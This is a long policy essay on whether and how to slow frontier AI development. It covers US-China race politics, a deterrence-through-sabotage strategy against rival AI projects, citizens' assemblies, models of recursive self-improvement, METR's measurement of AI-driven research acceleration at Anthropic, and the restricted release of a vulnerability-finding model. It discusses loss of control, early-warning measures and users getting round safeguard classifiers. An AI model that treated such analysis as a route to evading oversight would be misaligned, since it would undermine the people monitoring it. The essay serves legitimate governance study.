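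Liability is also a poor substitute for prevention when the harm could exceed what a company is worth. According to Hot Air, Anthropic was valued at about $1.5 trillion when it went public, which would cover a very expensive cyberattack but not a pandemic. After a permanent loss of control, there might be no courts left to hear a lawsuit. Liability and prevention are also compatible, since Amodei's November outline for legislation leaves existing liability in place.

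### The fear of losing the lead

The American government's main objection to a slowdown is that it would benefit China. On 26 September 2026, two weeks after Amodei's first essay, President Trump told reporters that the United States "is not going to be putting on brakes". According to ChinaTechNews' *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026), he compared warnings about AI with what he called the hoaxes of global warming and Russian interference. He said the people behind them wanted to stop American progress "because we're leading China by a lot", and he rejected cooperating with China on AI because "when you're leading, you don't open it up to each other".

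Others in his party gave the same reason. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said that if Congress rushed to regulate AI, "we will lose the race to China" (WYSO, *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown*, 2026). He preferred to let the companies take the lead in making AI safer. Jensen Huang, who then ran Nvidia, also dismissed the risks as overblown. Trump called them "a hoax" during a live telephone call with Huang (The Straits Times, *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*).

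The administration wants some oversight of AI. Before meeting President Xi on 24 September, Trump wrote "Our guardrail is the DOJ", meaning that the Department of Justice would watch the industry and step in if necessary. He wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and claimed that China did too, according to NDTV Profit's *Trump Says US, China Want To Leave AI Exactly Where It Is*. Prosecutors can punish a company for breaking the law, but they cannot easily slow down legal AI development.

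Trump repeated his position at a summit in Shenzhen in November. He called AI "almost completely good", with some bad elements that needed careful management, and said the United States would oppose "any form of robust regulation". Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* reports that, days earlier, his Commerce Department had issued a rule requiring data-centre operators in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil to get an American licence before exporting advanced chips to customers there. The rule was meant to keep China from using such chips abroad. The administration is therefore willing to control who gets the means to build strong AI, and objects mainly to controls on how fast American companies build it.

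A slowdown does use up a lead, but how quickly depends on its depth. If China keeps its present speed, then:

time until the lead is gone = lead ÷ (1 − new pace as a fraction of the old)

With an eight-month lead, American companies could work at three-quarters of their present pace for 32 months before China caught up, or at half pace for 16. If they stopped altogether, China would catch up in eight. According to Eunews' *AI, Europe Must Build the Other Road* (2026), Amodei thinks that democratic countries cannot slow down by more than America's lead, and that a wider lead would leave more room to go slowly and more leverage for a later agreement.

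On this reasoning, if the United States is leading "by a lot", as Trump claims, it can slow down somewhat without losing its lead. The objection is much stronger if the lead is short. The formula's assumptions could also be wrong in either direction. China's progress may slow if its companies have fewer new American models to learn from, while a theft could suddenly end the lead.

A fast step makes the lead both more valuable and more dangerous. Even a lead of a few months is then worth a great deal, so the leading country's government has the most reason to refuse a slowdown when supporters of coordination most want one. But the lead is useful only if the country can control what it has built. Trump takes that control for granted in his argument, and it is the main thing Amodei and Christiano doubt.

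Amodei's way of preserving the American lead also makes an agreement harder to reach. He wants the United States to keep restricting China's access to advanced chips, and China's foreign ministry was responding partly to this when it warned against "vicious competition". ChinaTechNews' *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026) reports that others besides the Global Times suspected an American attempt to stay ahead. The suspicion is not unreasonable, since the proposal would slow both countries while the United States kept the better hardware.

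### Deterrence without an agreement

States might also slow one another down without signing anything. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang describe how in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They call the idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, in which each side refrained from a nuclear attack because the other could retaliate. With AI, the threat is to sabotage a rival's project before it succeeds. The mechanism works roughly as follows:

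1. One state makes a dash for superintelligence. Its rivals expect to lose either way, because it may use the system to dominate them or may lose control of the system and endanger everyone.
2. The rivals use spies and hackers to learn how far the project has got.
3. If they feel threatened, they sabotage it. They might begin by secretly spoiling training runs, then openly attack data centres or power supplies through computer networks, and finally bomb the facilities.
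4. Every state knows that its own projects are vulnerable in the same way, so it avoids a dash that would provoke an attack.

Hendrycks and his co-authors say they are describing a situation that may soon exist, and are not calling for attacks on other countries. They think states could make it more stable by telling one another how they would respond to particular actions, and by building large data centres away from cities so that a strike would kill fewer people.

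Deterrence is attractive because it needs little trust. A treaty fails if one side secretly breaks it, but a state can threaten sabotage without anyone's consent. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes deterrence as promising because it could remove the incentive to race. It also warns that deterrence could lead to military escalation, and says that deterrence would probably delay advanced AI rather than stop it permanently.

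Deterrence is most doubtful when AI capabilities jump quickly, because it needs a red line that both sides can see. A nuclear explosion is unmistakable and satellites can detect a missile launch within minutes, but there is no comparable signal when a company's AI begins to improve itself quickly. From outside, a data centre running a hundred thousand copies of an AI that does research may look much like one that answers customers' questions. The developer does not have to start a huge new training run or release anything.

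Even fairly good spies would produce many false alarms. Suppose a state observes 100 suspicious changes in its rival's data centres, of which two are real dashes for superintelligence. Its analysts recognise 90% of the real ones and wrongly raise the alarm over 10% of the others. On average, they will raise 1.8 correct alarms and 9.8 false ones, so about one alarm in six is real. A government that attacks after every alarm will mostly attack ordinary projects, but if it waits for better evidence, the dash may be over before it acts.

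Supporters can answer that sabotage can be milder than a nuclear strike. If secretly damaging a training run sets a rival back only a few weeks, a state can tolerate some false alarms. An unclear red line might even make governments more cautious, since they would have to stay well away from it. This defence is reasonable as long as milder sabotage works, but states are likely to protect their most important projects better over time. *Against racing to AGI* points out that if frontier projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, deterrence would depend on the threat of missiles, which would be dangerously unstable.

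Deterrence also offers little to people who oppose a slowdown because they want their country to stay ahead. Rivals most want to sabotage the leading country's project, so that country would have to restrain itself to avoid an attack. Its rivals would choose the point at which it had to do so, and there would be no inspections to show that they were restraining themselves too.

### Letting citizens set the pace

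In all of these arguments, a few executives, officials or generals end up deciding how fast AI should develop. In *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, Austin (2026) objects that nobody elected the executives and that the American government seems unwilling to restrain them. She cites Altman's remark that the world should "accept some bad things happening" in return for AI's benefits, and a Wall Street Journal poll in which 57% of Americans favoured immediate federal regulation and 63% favoured pausing AI development and data-centre construction to put safeguards in place. Pollsters don't ask people to weigh a pause against its drawbacks in polls of this kind, but the results undermine any claim that the public has chosen rapid development.

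In the essay *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026), the political scientist Hélène Landemore and Taiwan's cyber ambassador, Audrey Tang, propose giving the decision to a citizens' assembly. Such assemblies are groups of ordinary people, usually chosen by lot to resemble the wider population, who hear evidence and discuss a question before making recommendations. This one would represent humanity's diversity and be independent of both the AI companies and national governments.

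Landemore and Tang think the race resembles a stag hunt rather than a prisoner's dilemma. In a stag hunt, hunters can catch a stag only if they all cooperate, but any of them can catch a hare alone. Suppose a safely paced transition is worth 10 to each country, racing is worth 4 whatever the other country does, and slowing down alone is worth nothing. A country should then slow down if it thinks the other is more than 40% likely to do so, because the expected value of slowing down is then more than 4. In a prisoner's dilemma, racing would be the better choice even if the other country were certain to slow down.

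The difference matters because players in a stag hunt need only reassurance, which here means a way to verify that others are slowing down and a witness whom everyone believes. Landemore and Tang argue that evaluators whom the companies engage, and who apply the companies' own risk thresholds, cannot reassure a rival company, let alone a rival government. This is the critics' complaint about METR and Accenture, but Landemore and Tang use it to argue for a more independent witness, while Sacks uses it to argue against the whole framework.

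Their argument is convincing only if both governments prefer a shared slowdown to winning. Trump's remark that "whoever wins AI, wins" suggests that he does not. If he values an American victory at 12 in the example above, he should race even if he is sure China will slow down, and no witness could change that. Somebody would first have to persuade him that victory is worth less than he thinks, perhaps because the winner may lose control of the AI.

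An assembly would nevertheless answer some of the other objections to government control. Its members would have no company to protect or army to command, and lobbyists could not know years ahead whom to win over. Their judgement would be most useful on questions that are partly about values, such as how much risk to accept for earlier medical advances. They would still depend on experts to estimate the risk, and whoever chose those experts would have considerable influence.

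A few hundred people may not seem representative of eight billion. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) suggests that AI tools could help, and reports that the British government used them to process the views of more than 100,000 people before its 2023 AI Safety Summit. Landemore has also proposed consulting people through the companies' own chatbots. Noema's *AI Needs Public Feedback At Scale Before It’s Too Late* quotes her pointing out that ChatGPT passed a billion monthly users in June. Chatbots would reach far more people than any assembly could. But the companies would be running a consultation about their own regulation, so somebody independent would have to write the questions and check the summaries.

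A global assembly would also have no way to enforce its decisions. Patel and Wilson (2025), in *Could a Global Citizens’ Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?*, describe one that its organisers were already setting up, at first to deal with climate change. Such a body can put pressure on governments, but the US and Chinese governments would have to agree to follow its advice on AI, and neither has.

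Assemblies are also slow. France's citizens' convention on climate took about nine months, and a fast step might be nearly complete by then. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* suggests that citizens could meet in advance to set limits on what officials may do in an emergency, and meet again afterwards to judge whether officials kept to them. For instance, citizens might decide beforehand what evidence would justify a temporary halt to AI research and how long officials could maintain it without asking them again.

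## How fast the step from AGI to superintelligence could be

A nine-month citizens' assembly could finish too late if the step from AGI to superintelligence is short. Researchers can only estimate its length indirectly, by modelling what would happen once AI does AI research and by measuring how much AI already speeds that research up. The models show which quantities matter, but existing data leave those quantities very uncertain. The measurements are good evidence of a speed-up at one company, although it has kept most of the supporting data secret.

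### A model of the loop

Economists who study research usually assume that progress depends on how much effort people put in and on how hard the remaining ideas are to find. For AI software, this gives:

growth rate of A = k · E^λ · A^(−β)

*A* is how much useful work the software gets out of a given amount of hardware, *E* is research effort, and *k* is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much extra effort helps. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is lower, the speedup is smaller because some of them duplicate one another's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as the software improves, so it plays a similar role to recalcitrance in Bostrom's model.

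While humans do the research, *E* grows only as fast as companies can hire. Suppose that AI takes over all of the research and the amount of hardware stays the same. Software that is twice as efficient can then run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, so *E* rises in proportion to *A*. Absorbing the proportion into *k*, the equation becomes:

growth rate of A = k · A^(λ − β)

The outcome depends on whether λ is larger than β, which researchers usually express as the ratio r = λ/β. If r is above 1, each doubling of the software level takes less time than the last. If r is exactly 1, every doubling takes the same time. If r is below 1, the software keeps improving, but each doubling takes longer than the last.

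The table below is illustrative arithmetic and not a forecast. It assumes that λ is 1 and that the first doubling takes six months. Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times as efficient.

| r | Time needed for each doubling | First three doublings | All ten doublings | Tenth doubling alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Falls by 29% each time | 13 months | 20 months | 8 days |
| 1 | Stays the same | 18 months | 60 months | 6 months |
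| 0.7 | Rises by 35% each time | 25 months | 27 years | 7 years |

The six months assumed for the first doubling is close to the present pace. Genewein and colleagues cite estimates that algorithms have become about three times as efficient every year over the past decade, and perhaps six times for modern models. Those rates imply a doubling about every seven and a half or four and a half months. But the first doubling could come much sooner if AGI suddenly gave a company a far larger research workforce. If that doubling took one month, all the times in the table would shrink to a sixth, and ten doublings would take a little over three months with r at 2.

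The number of doublings the step requires is also unclear. A developer could use a thousandfold gain in efficiency to run a thousand times as many copies of the same AGI, which might or might not amount to superintelligence. If three doublings are enough, the step takes between one and about two years in all three cases, and r hardly matters. If it takes ten, r determines whether the step is fast or lasts a generation. People who argue about r therefore often assume, without saying so, that superintelligence is many doublings away.

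### Estimates of r

Researchers can estimate r from past growth in research effort and software efficiency. If research effort grows steadily for a long time, the model implies that software efficiency grows r times as fast. An r of 1.2 means that efficiency doubles 1.2 times each time research effort doubles.

Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of Forethought used a range of 0.4 to 3.6 for r, with 1.2 in the middle, in their 2025 paper *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* Under the table's assumptions, ten doublings would take 38 months if r is 1.2 and 15 months if it is 3.6. If r is 0.4, they would take about 9,000 years, so in practice the loop would stall and progress would depend on new hardware.

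Davidson and Houlden also let r fall as software approaches the limits of what its hardware allows. They thought it about 60% likely that the loop would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about 20% likely that it would compress more than ten years. For both estimates, they assumed that AI had already fully automated AI research. The estimates depend heavily on their judgement about the inputs, but suggest that a fast step is a serious possibility and the most extreme versions are less likely.

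r is hard to estimate from history partly because research staff and computing hardware grew together. If efficiency improved while a company hired more people and bought more chips, we can't tell from the record how much each contributed. This matters a great deal for a loop in which the number of researchers grows far faster than the number of chips.

### Whether experiments need more hardware

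The main argument against a fast step is that AI researchers, however many there are, would have to wait for chips to test their ideas on.

A simple way to include this is to give labour (*L*) and experimental compute (*C*) equal weight in research effort:

E = L^½ · C^½

If AI multiplies labour by 100 and compute stays the same, research effort rises only tenfold. In the loop, each doubling of the software level therefore raises effort by about 41% instead of 100%, which halves the effective value of r. A loop with an r of 2 would behave like one with an r of 1, and ten doublings would take 60 months instead of 20.

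The bottleneck could also be stricter than this. Suppose a project takes ten days of thinking and programming and ten days of waiting for experiments to run. If AI does the first part ten times as fast, the project takes 11 days instead of 20. Even infinitely fast thinking could only reduce it to ten days, so on this view no number of AI researchers could more than double the pace until the company bought more hardware.

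Supporters of a fast step can reply that better algorithms also reduce the compute that experiments need, so a test that needs 900 chips this year may need only 300 next year. This is a good reply for research where small experiments reliably predict how large models will behave, because researchers can then run more useful experiments on the same hardware as the software improves. It fails if researchers have to test ideas at the scale of the latest models, because those experiments stay as large as the hardware allows. AIs doing the research might also choose experiments better than people do, though nobody knows by how much.

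The disagreement is mostly about how easily labour can replace compute. Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, who discussed a paper on the economics of the feedback loop for METR in July 2026, also ask whether the loop could be strong enough to sustain itself.

### Superintelligence without the loop

The step from AGI to superintelligence could be fast even if recursive improvement is slow. Genewein and colleagues describe four pathways, only one of which is recursive improvement. Developers could also scale up AGI with more computing power, or find a new paradigm to replace present methods. Superintelligence could also emerge from many AI agents working together, much as a company can do things that none of its employees could do alone. Several of these could happen at once.

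The scaling pathway already moves quickly. Genewein and colleagues multiply three yearly trends:

1. Hardware gives about 1.5 times as much computing per dollar.
2. Investment in that hardware grows about 2.5 times.
3. Algorithms become about three times as efficient.

Together these increase "effective compute" about 11-fold a year, rounded down to tenfold. At that rate, it grows a thousandfold in three years, while a loop on fixed hardware with an r of 1 would need five years. If the trends continued for ten years, effective compute would grow ten-billion-fold.

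Investment probably cannot keep growing 2.5-fold a year for long, because it would be almost a hundred times as large after five years. Genewein and colleagues think that even without this growth, better hardware and algorithms would cut the cost of running a fixed AI workload by at least a factor of four every year. A task that costs $1 billion in computing today would then cost at most about $250,000 in six years. The abilities of today's best models would therefore become cheap even if no better models were developed.

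It is unclear whether frontier AI capabilities grow as fast as effective compute. If each new capability needs ten times as much compute as the last, a tenfold increase in compute every year brings only linear progress. If capability grows in proportion to compute, progress is exponential. Genewein and colleagues say a definitive answer is impossible, though benchmark results have accelerated in recent years.

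They also discuss other frictions. High-quality training data could run out, although developers might replace it with data that models generate in simulations or by acting in the real world. Developers may reach the limits of the present paradigm by the end of the decade. More advanced models may also need much more computing power to run, and customers will compete with researchers for it. A shortage of chips for serving customers would slow the loop much as a shortage of chips for experiments would.

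Any of these frictions would eventually turn accelerating growth into an S-shaped curve, but AI could still reach superintelligence before the curve flattens. The frictions are strong evidence against growth without limit, but we can infer little from them about whether growth levels off before or after AI surpasses large organisations of experts.

### METR's measurement at Anthropic

The best direct evidence on whether AI speeds up AI research comes from Anthropic, which a small team studied for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic gave the team benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal training data and time with its researchers from 12 August to 29 October. The team interviewed about 15 employees but did not try the unreleased models itself.

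Most of the team concluded that by October Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This applied only to tasks with clear instructions and an answer that somebody can grade. The team would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

Part of the evidence was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines results from many benchmarks. METR plotted each model's score against the date when most Anthropic employees could use it, so that unreleased models could be included. Three of these finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* After October 2025, the scores rose 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

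The interval makes the result look more certain than it is, because it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 when METR varied its assumption about the relative difficulty of the benchmarks' tasks, and most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate also fell to 1.4 when the analysis included other companies' models.

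METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It thought other causes had probably mattered a good deal in late 2025, but its subjective estimate was that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. Anthropic's own staff did not agree on the figure. If the pace doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone raised it to about 1.8 times the old rate.

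Outsiders cannot check most of this, because Anthropic removed the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), arguing that the details were commercially sensitive and might show other companies how to go faster. The second reason is fair for a company that wants the industry to slow down. But the redactions leave readers relying on METR's judgement, and a regulator would need to see the full report.

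### Surveys and other indirect measures

Anthropic's employees report much larger effects. In informal polls on the company's messaging system, they estimated on average that its best internal model made them 12 times as productive, about double their estimate for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR gave these answers very little weight because people had put little effort into them, and because employees feeling more productive at their own work doesn't mean the company advances faster by the same factor.

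Other surveys give good reasons for this caution. Participants in a survey that METR (2026) published in May said that AI tools made them about three times as fast but increased the value of their work by a factor of only 1.4 to 2. In its review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) criticised the company's staff survey for its small sample and the framing of its questions, and noted that well-calibrated answers to such questions are hard to get.

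Output is easier to count but harder to interpret, because when AI makes code easier to produce, developers may use it for less valuable purposes, such as testing ideas they would previously have rejected after a moment's thought. Anthropic reported that its contributors merge eight times as much code a day as they did before AI. METR's Thomas Kwa infers from standard economic assumptions that AI coding agents make individual researchers more than twice as productive, though some of his colleagues disagree.

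Anthropic's R&D Automation Index measures how much of the company's AI research Claude leads under human supervision. Anthropic put that share at under 1% in February 2026 and 26% in August, and noted that its own models made the ratings. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by Mowshowitz, quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and has automated nearly all of it by the end of that year.

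Two data points can support very different forecasts. If the share keeps rising by about four percentage points a month, it reaches 90% near the end of 2027. If it follows the S-shaped curve typical of new technologies, starting from 1% in February 2026, it reaches 90% around February 2027. It could also stall at 60% if AI does the remaining tasks badly. The index is therefore good evidence that AI's role grew quickly in 2026, but weak evidence about when people will have no role left.

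### How Anthropic could report less than a doubling

Anthropic's statements looked more cautious than METR's, though both can be right. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, put the acceleration at less than a factor of two, and as late as September the company had found no sustained doubling.

The simplest explanation for the difference is that the August report covered models up to mid-July, while METR's analysis ran to October. Mowshowitz recalls that Anthropic's system card for Opus 5.5 estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 in September. A later card, for Haiku 5.5, put it at 1.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure was higher because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released.

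Rounding also accounted for some of the difference. According to METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the models of mid-July might plausibly have already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. One figure in the private version of the report implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97. "Less than a factor of two" was literally true of that figure, but "about two" would have been more informative. Brinsa adds that the private report called it plausible that the overall acceleration exceeded two, although Anthropic thought its central estimate, just below two, was more likely to be too high than too low.

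Anthropic's threshold is also harder to meet than METR's headline suggests. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) lists the conditions. The company must observe or expect two years' worth of progress in one year, compared both with the pace it would expect without significant help from AI and with its fastest long stretch of progress before AI helped. Automation must plausibly explain a substantial part of the change, and progress must seem likely to accelerate further if the trend continues. METR compared the pace with March 2024 to October 2025, which may have been an unusually slow period for Anthropic. Progress could be twice as fast as in that period and still less than twice as fast as in the company's best earlier years.

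By November the gap had mostly closed. On 10 November, Anthropic said in a filing for its stock-market listing that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. The day before, it had said in the system card for Mythos 5.2 that this model did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the system card assessed a single model, while the filing considered the overall trend. But it would be wrong to keep citing Anthropic's earlier figures as evidence that no doubling had happened.

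### Objections to the measurement

80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports that the philosopher Toby Ord accepts the scores but interprets them differently. Mythos came from a much larger training run than its predecessors, and such runs usually bring a one-off jump in ability. Excluding that jump, Ord estimates that the underlying pace is 1.4 times the old one. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the index used to rise by 10 points a year and rose by 19 in the past year. If 5 of those points came from the jump, the underlying pace is 14 points a year.

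Ord's reading is plausible for public models. Mowshowitz concedes that someone who looked only at those could see a jump at Mythos and otherwise no change in the rate. The newer internal models make a lasting change more likely, because they continued along the steeper line after the jump. According to 80,000 Hours, the redacted evidence also made METR take the higher figure more seriously, but it can hardly persuade people who are not allowed to see it.

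Anthropic may also have been catching up with its rivals, which would explain why the estimate falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. METR suggests that Anthropic might instead have tuned its models less to the benchmarks than its competitors did. The economist Karthik Tadepalli tried to test this with public data, expecting to cast doubt on METR's result, but ended up convinced by it.

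Another objection is that AI progress can speed up even if AI does none of the research. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) fitted several curves to four measures of capability and compared how well each curve predicted held-out data. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch AI attributed to models that reason step by step. Human researchers developed that method, and a new method of this kind can speed up progress for a year or two before its gains run out. METR's attribution of 80% to AI is an attempt to rule this out for late 2026, but it rests on some of the most heavily redacted evidence.

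The writer Ramez Naam was even more sceptical. In a September 2026 essay asking where the "intelligence explosion" was, he interpreted the results of OpenAI's models on real research tasks as flat. His point matters because benchmarks consist mainly of tasks a computer can grade, whereas research involves deciding which question to ask. This limitation can also hide progress. METR notes that AI's scores on mathematics benchmarks have hardly accelerated, even though AI has recently solved problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

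The evidence as a whole supports an acceleration at Anthropic, probably by a factor of 1.4 to 2, with AI as a major cause by the autumn of 2026. It does not show that other companies or open-ended research have accelerated as much.

### What a doubled pace implies about the loop

The loop can sustain itself only if the pace keeps rising, so a single doubling is not enough. If the pace doubled once and then stayed there, ten doublings that used to take 60 months would take 30. The important question is how much further AI can raise the pace.

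Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted report, tried to work out what the doubling means for researchers. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons as follows:

1. Capability depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the software. Compute has not sped up, so software must supply all of the acceleration.
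2. Software progress must therefore have more than doubled, to perhaps two to three times its old rate.
3. Research needs both labour and experiments. If they matter equally, labour must have increased by the square of that, or about four to nine times.
4. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the increase needed today is larger still, maybe ten times.

The trends from Genewein and colleagues provide a check on the second step. If software previously improved sixfold a year and training compute grew fourfold, their combined growth was 24-fold a year. Doubling that rate on a logarithmic scale means reaching 24 squared, or 576-fold a year. With compute still growing fourfold, software would have to improve 144-fold a year, which is about 2.8 times as fast as before on the same scale.

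Cotra is struck by how close her answer of ten is to the 12 that employees reported. The agreement may be partly luck, because the polls are weak and she is uncertain about each step.

Her calculation is also a problem for people who think that a shortage of hardware will stop the loop. The more research depends on experiments, the more labour AI must have added to double the pace. If labour had a weight of only one third, the third step would use a cube instead of a square, and the required increase in labour would be between 8 and 27 times. Either AI is already adding an enormous amount of labour, or hardware matters less than they think, or most of the acceleration has some other cause. METR's interviews fit the second explanation fairly well. One researcher said that people used to skip experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, which suggests that labour was holding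 up research even when chips were available.

Once AI can program every experiment in minutes, waiting for chips might become the main constraint, and a second tenfold increase in research labour may achieve much less than the first. METR saw no significant bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data that would prevent further progress within 12 months. But it was not confident in this conclusion, and its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment.

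### Forecasts

Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher, was among those who shortened their forecasts after METR's report. He had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. He wrote that he had been seriously wrong and that, because of the report, he now thought superintelligence within one to two years was much more likely. Buck Shlegeris, another safety researcher, put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three. Cotra's "naive" extrapolation also reaches superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds.

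These are mostly forecasts of when superintelligence will arrive, so what they imply about how fast the step from AGI would be depends on when each forecaster expects AGI. Many of the shortest forecasts also extrapolate from a trend that is only a year old, which is a weak basis for predicting a change several times as large.

More than 20 researchers, including Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Pachocki, were more cautious in a September 2026 paper. They wrote that some tentative extrapolations suggest AI could automate months-long research projects by mid-2028. Such a system could do much of the work in the loop even if it were not superintelligent.

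Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) estimate in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that the total thinking AI can do grows more than 500 times as fast. Once the two are about equal in size, total research effort starts to grow at nearly the rate of AI. They think this would likely produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years, with the largest gains in fields such as mathematics and computer science, where researchers need few slow experiments. This argument does not require r to be above 1, because it relies on growth in hardware as well as software.

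Together, the models and measurements make a step of one to three years quite plausible. They don't rule out ten years or more, which could happen if experiments become the bottleneck, investment slows or superintelligence requires many more doublings than people expect.

### How much warning the measures would give

The current measures differ in how early they could reveal a fast step and in how far outsiders can trust them:

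| Measure | Who produces it | Main weakness as a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Public capability indexes | Independent groups such as Epoch AI | They omit models that companies have not released |
| Anthropic's capability index | Anthropic, with one review by METR | It rises only after the research has been done |
| R&D Automation Index | Anthropic, using its own models as raters | It measures who leads the work and not what the work achieves |
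| Staff polls | Anthropic | They record personal impressions |
| Threshold based on expected progress | Anthropic | The company has not published the forecasts |

Benchmark trends give the least warning, because a new model's scores reflect research that its developer finished earlier. The change that METR measured began around October 2025, and METR reported it 13 months later, in November 2026. If r is 2 and ten doublings take 20 months, an independent assessment with the same delay would appear when the software had doubled about three times, and the other seven doublings would follow in the next seven months.

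A regular assessment could be quicker than the first one, but the early part of a fast step looks much like the early part of a slow one. In the three cases at the start of this section, the second doubling finishes after 10, 12 or 14 months. By then the pace has doubled if r is 2 and is unchanged if r is 1. METR needed 11 weeks of unusually good access to measure a roughly twofold difference, and its plausible range still ran from 1.3 to 3.

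Anthropic has admitted to the same difficulty. In its October filing, it warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. Zinner compared versions of the filing and found that, a week later, Anthropic had added that this had already happened. Letting the threshold depend on expected progress is sensible because the company can then act before the benchmark results arrive. But outsiders cannot check the expectation without seeing the forecasts, and Anthropic does not say in the filing which future models it means or how much acceleration it expects from them.

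Other developers have published less. An acceleration at a company that has not invited evaluators could go unnoticed for longer.

A warning of several months helps only if institutions can react in time, and they don't speed up along with the technology. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of the US Food and Drug Administration, which held a key meeting on emergency approval of the Pfizer-BioNTech COVID vaccine almost a month after the trial results, possibly because it had to announce such meetings at least 15 days ahead. This happened even though officials were trying to hurry. If technology advanced ten times as fast, a month's delay would span ten months of progress at today's rate.

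## Wide access or controlled release

If institutions get only a few months' warning of a rapid advance in AI, few measures can give them more time. One is for a developer to restrict who may use its newest model, which it can do in a day without a treaty or a new law. But the restriction only delays outside use of the model's abilities, and it also keeps them from people who would use them well.

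### What each side gains

Wide access exposes faults that testers missed, keeps power dispersed, and lets a small clinic or a student benefit from a new model at the same time as a bank. It also equips far more defenders than any developer could select, because most organisations with software to protect will never be on a developer's list of partners.

Controlled release keeps tools away from attackers for a while, which gives defenders time to prepare. Prothom Alo's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development* mentions a September 2026 report in which Anthropic described how several actors had used its Claude models for weapons development, cyber operations, surveillance and fraud. Restricting access also makes it harder for rivals to copy a model by distillation, which means training another model on large numbers of its answers.

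Many AI abilities help both attackers and defenders. A model that finds a flaw in a program can help the program's owner fix the flaw or help a criminal exploit it. Who gains more from a release depends largely on how quickly owners can make repairs, so a developer may have good reason to release one ability widely and withhold another.

Developers can choose between roughly four degrees of access:

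| Degree | Who can use the model | What the developer can still do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use only | Its own staff | Change or withdraw anything | Outsiders neither benefit nor learn |
| Chosen partners | Organisations it has vetted | Withdraw access | Most defenders are left out |
| Public access with some abilities withheld | Almost anyone, through the developer's servers | Tighten or loosen safeguards | Users may get round the safeguards |
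| Open weights | Anyone with suitable hardware | Nothing | Users can remove the safeguards |

Developers mostly rely on classifiers to withhold an ability. These are separate programs that check requests and answers for signs of misuse. A stricter classifier stops more attackers but also blocks more legitimate work, often by security staff or biologists. All of these controls except open weights also depend on nobody stealing the model.

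### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not release it to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) claimed that AI models could now surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. Mythos Preview had already found thousands of serious flaws, including a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

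Anthropic gave its Claude Mythos preview to 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They were to use it for defence. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits, after which participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners* reports that Anthropic later invited about 150 more organisations.

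The company reasoned that similar abilities would soon spread to less careful developers, and that its own safeguards were not yet good enough for a public release. The software developer Simon Willison found this persuasive. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026), he interpreted the restricted release as a way to give the whole software industry time to prepare.

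The partners found flaws quickly. Anthropic reported on 22 May that together they had found more than ten thousand of high or critical severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Claude model.

Repairs to open-source software, which volunteers often maintain, went much more slowly. By the same date, maintainers had fixed 75 of the estimated 530 high- or critical-severity flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. The Cloud Security Alliance reports that 97 of all 1,596 disclosed open-source findings had been fixed. Serious flaws took two weeks to fix on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly because they could not keep up.

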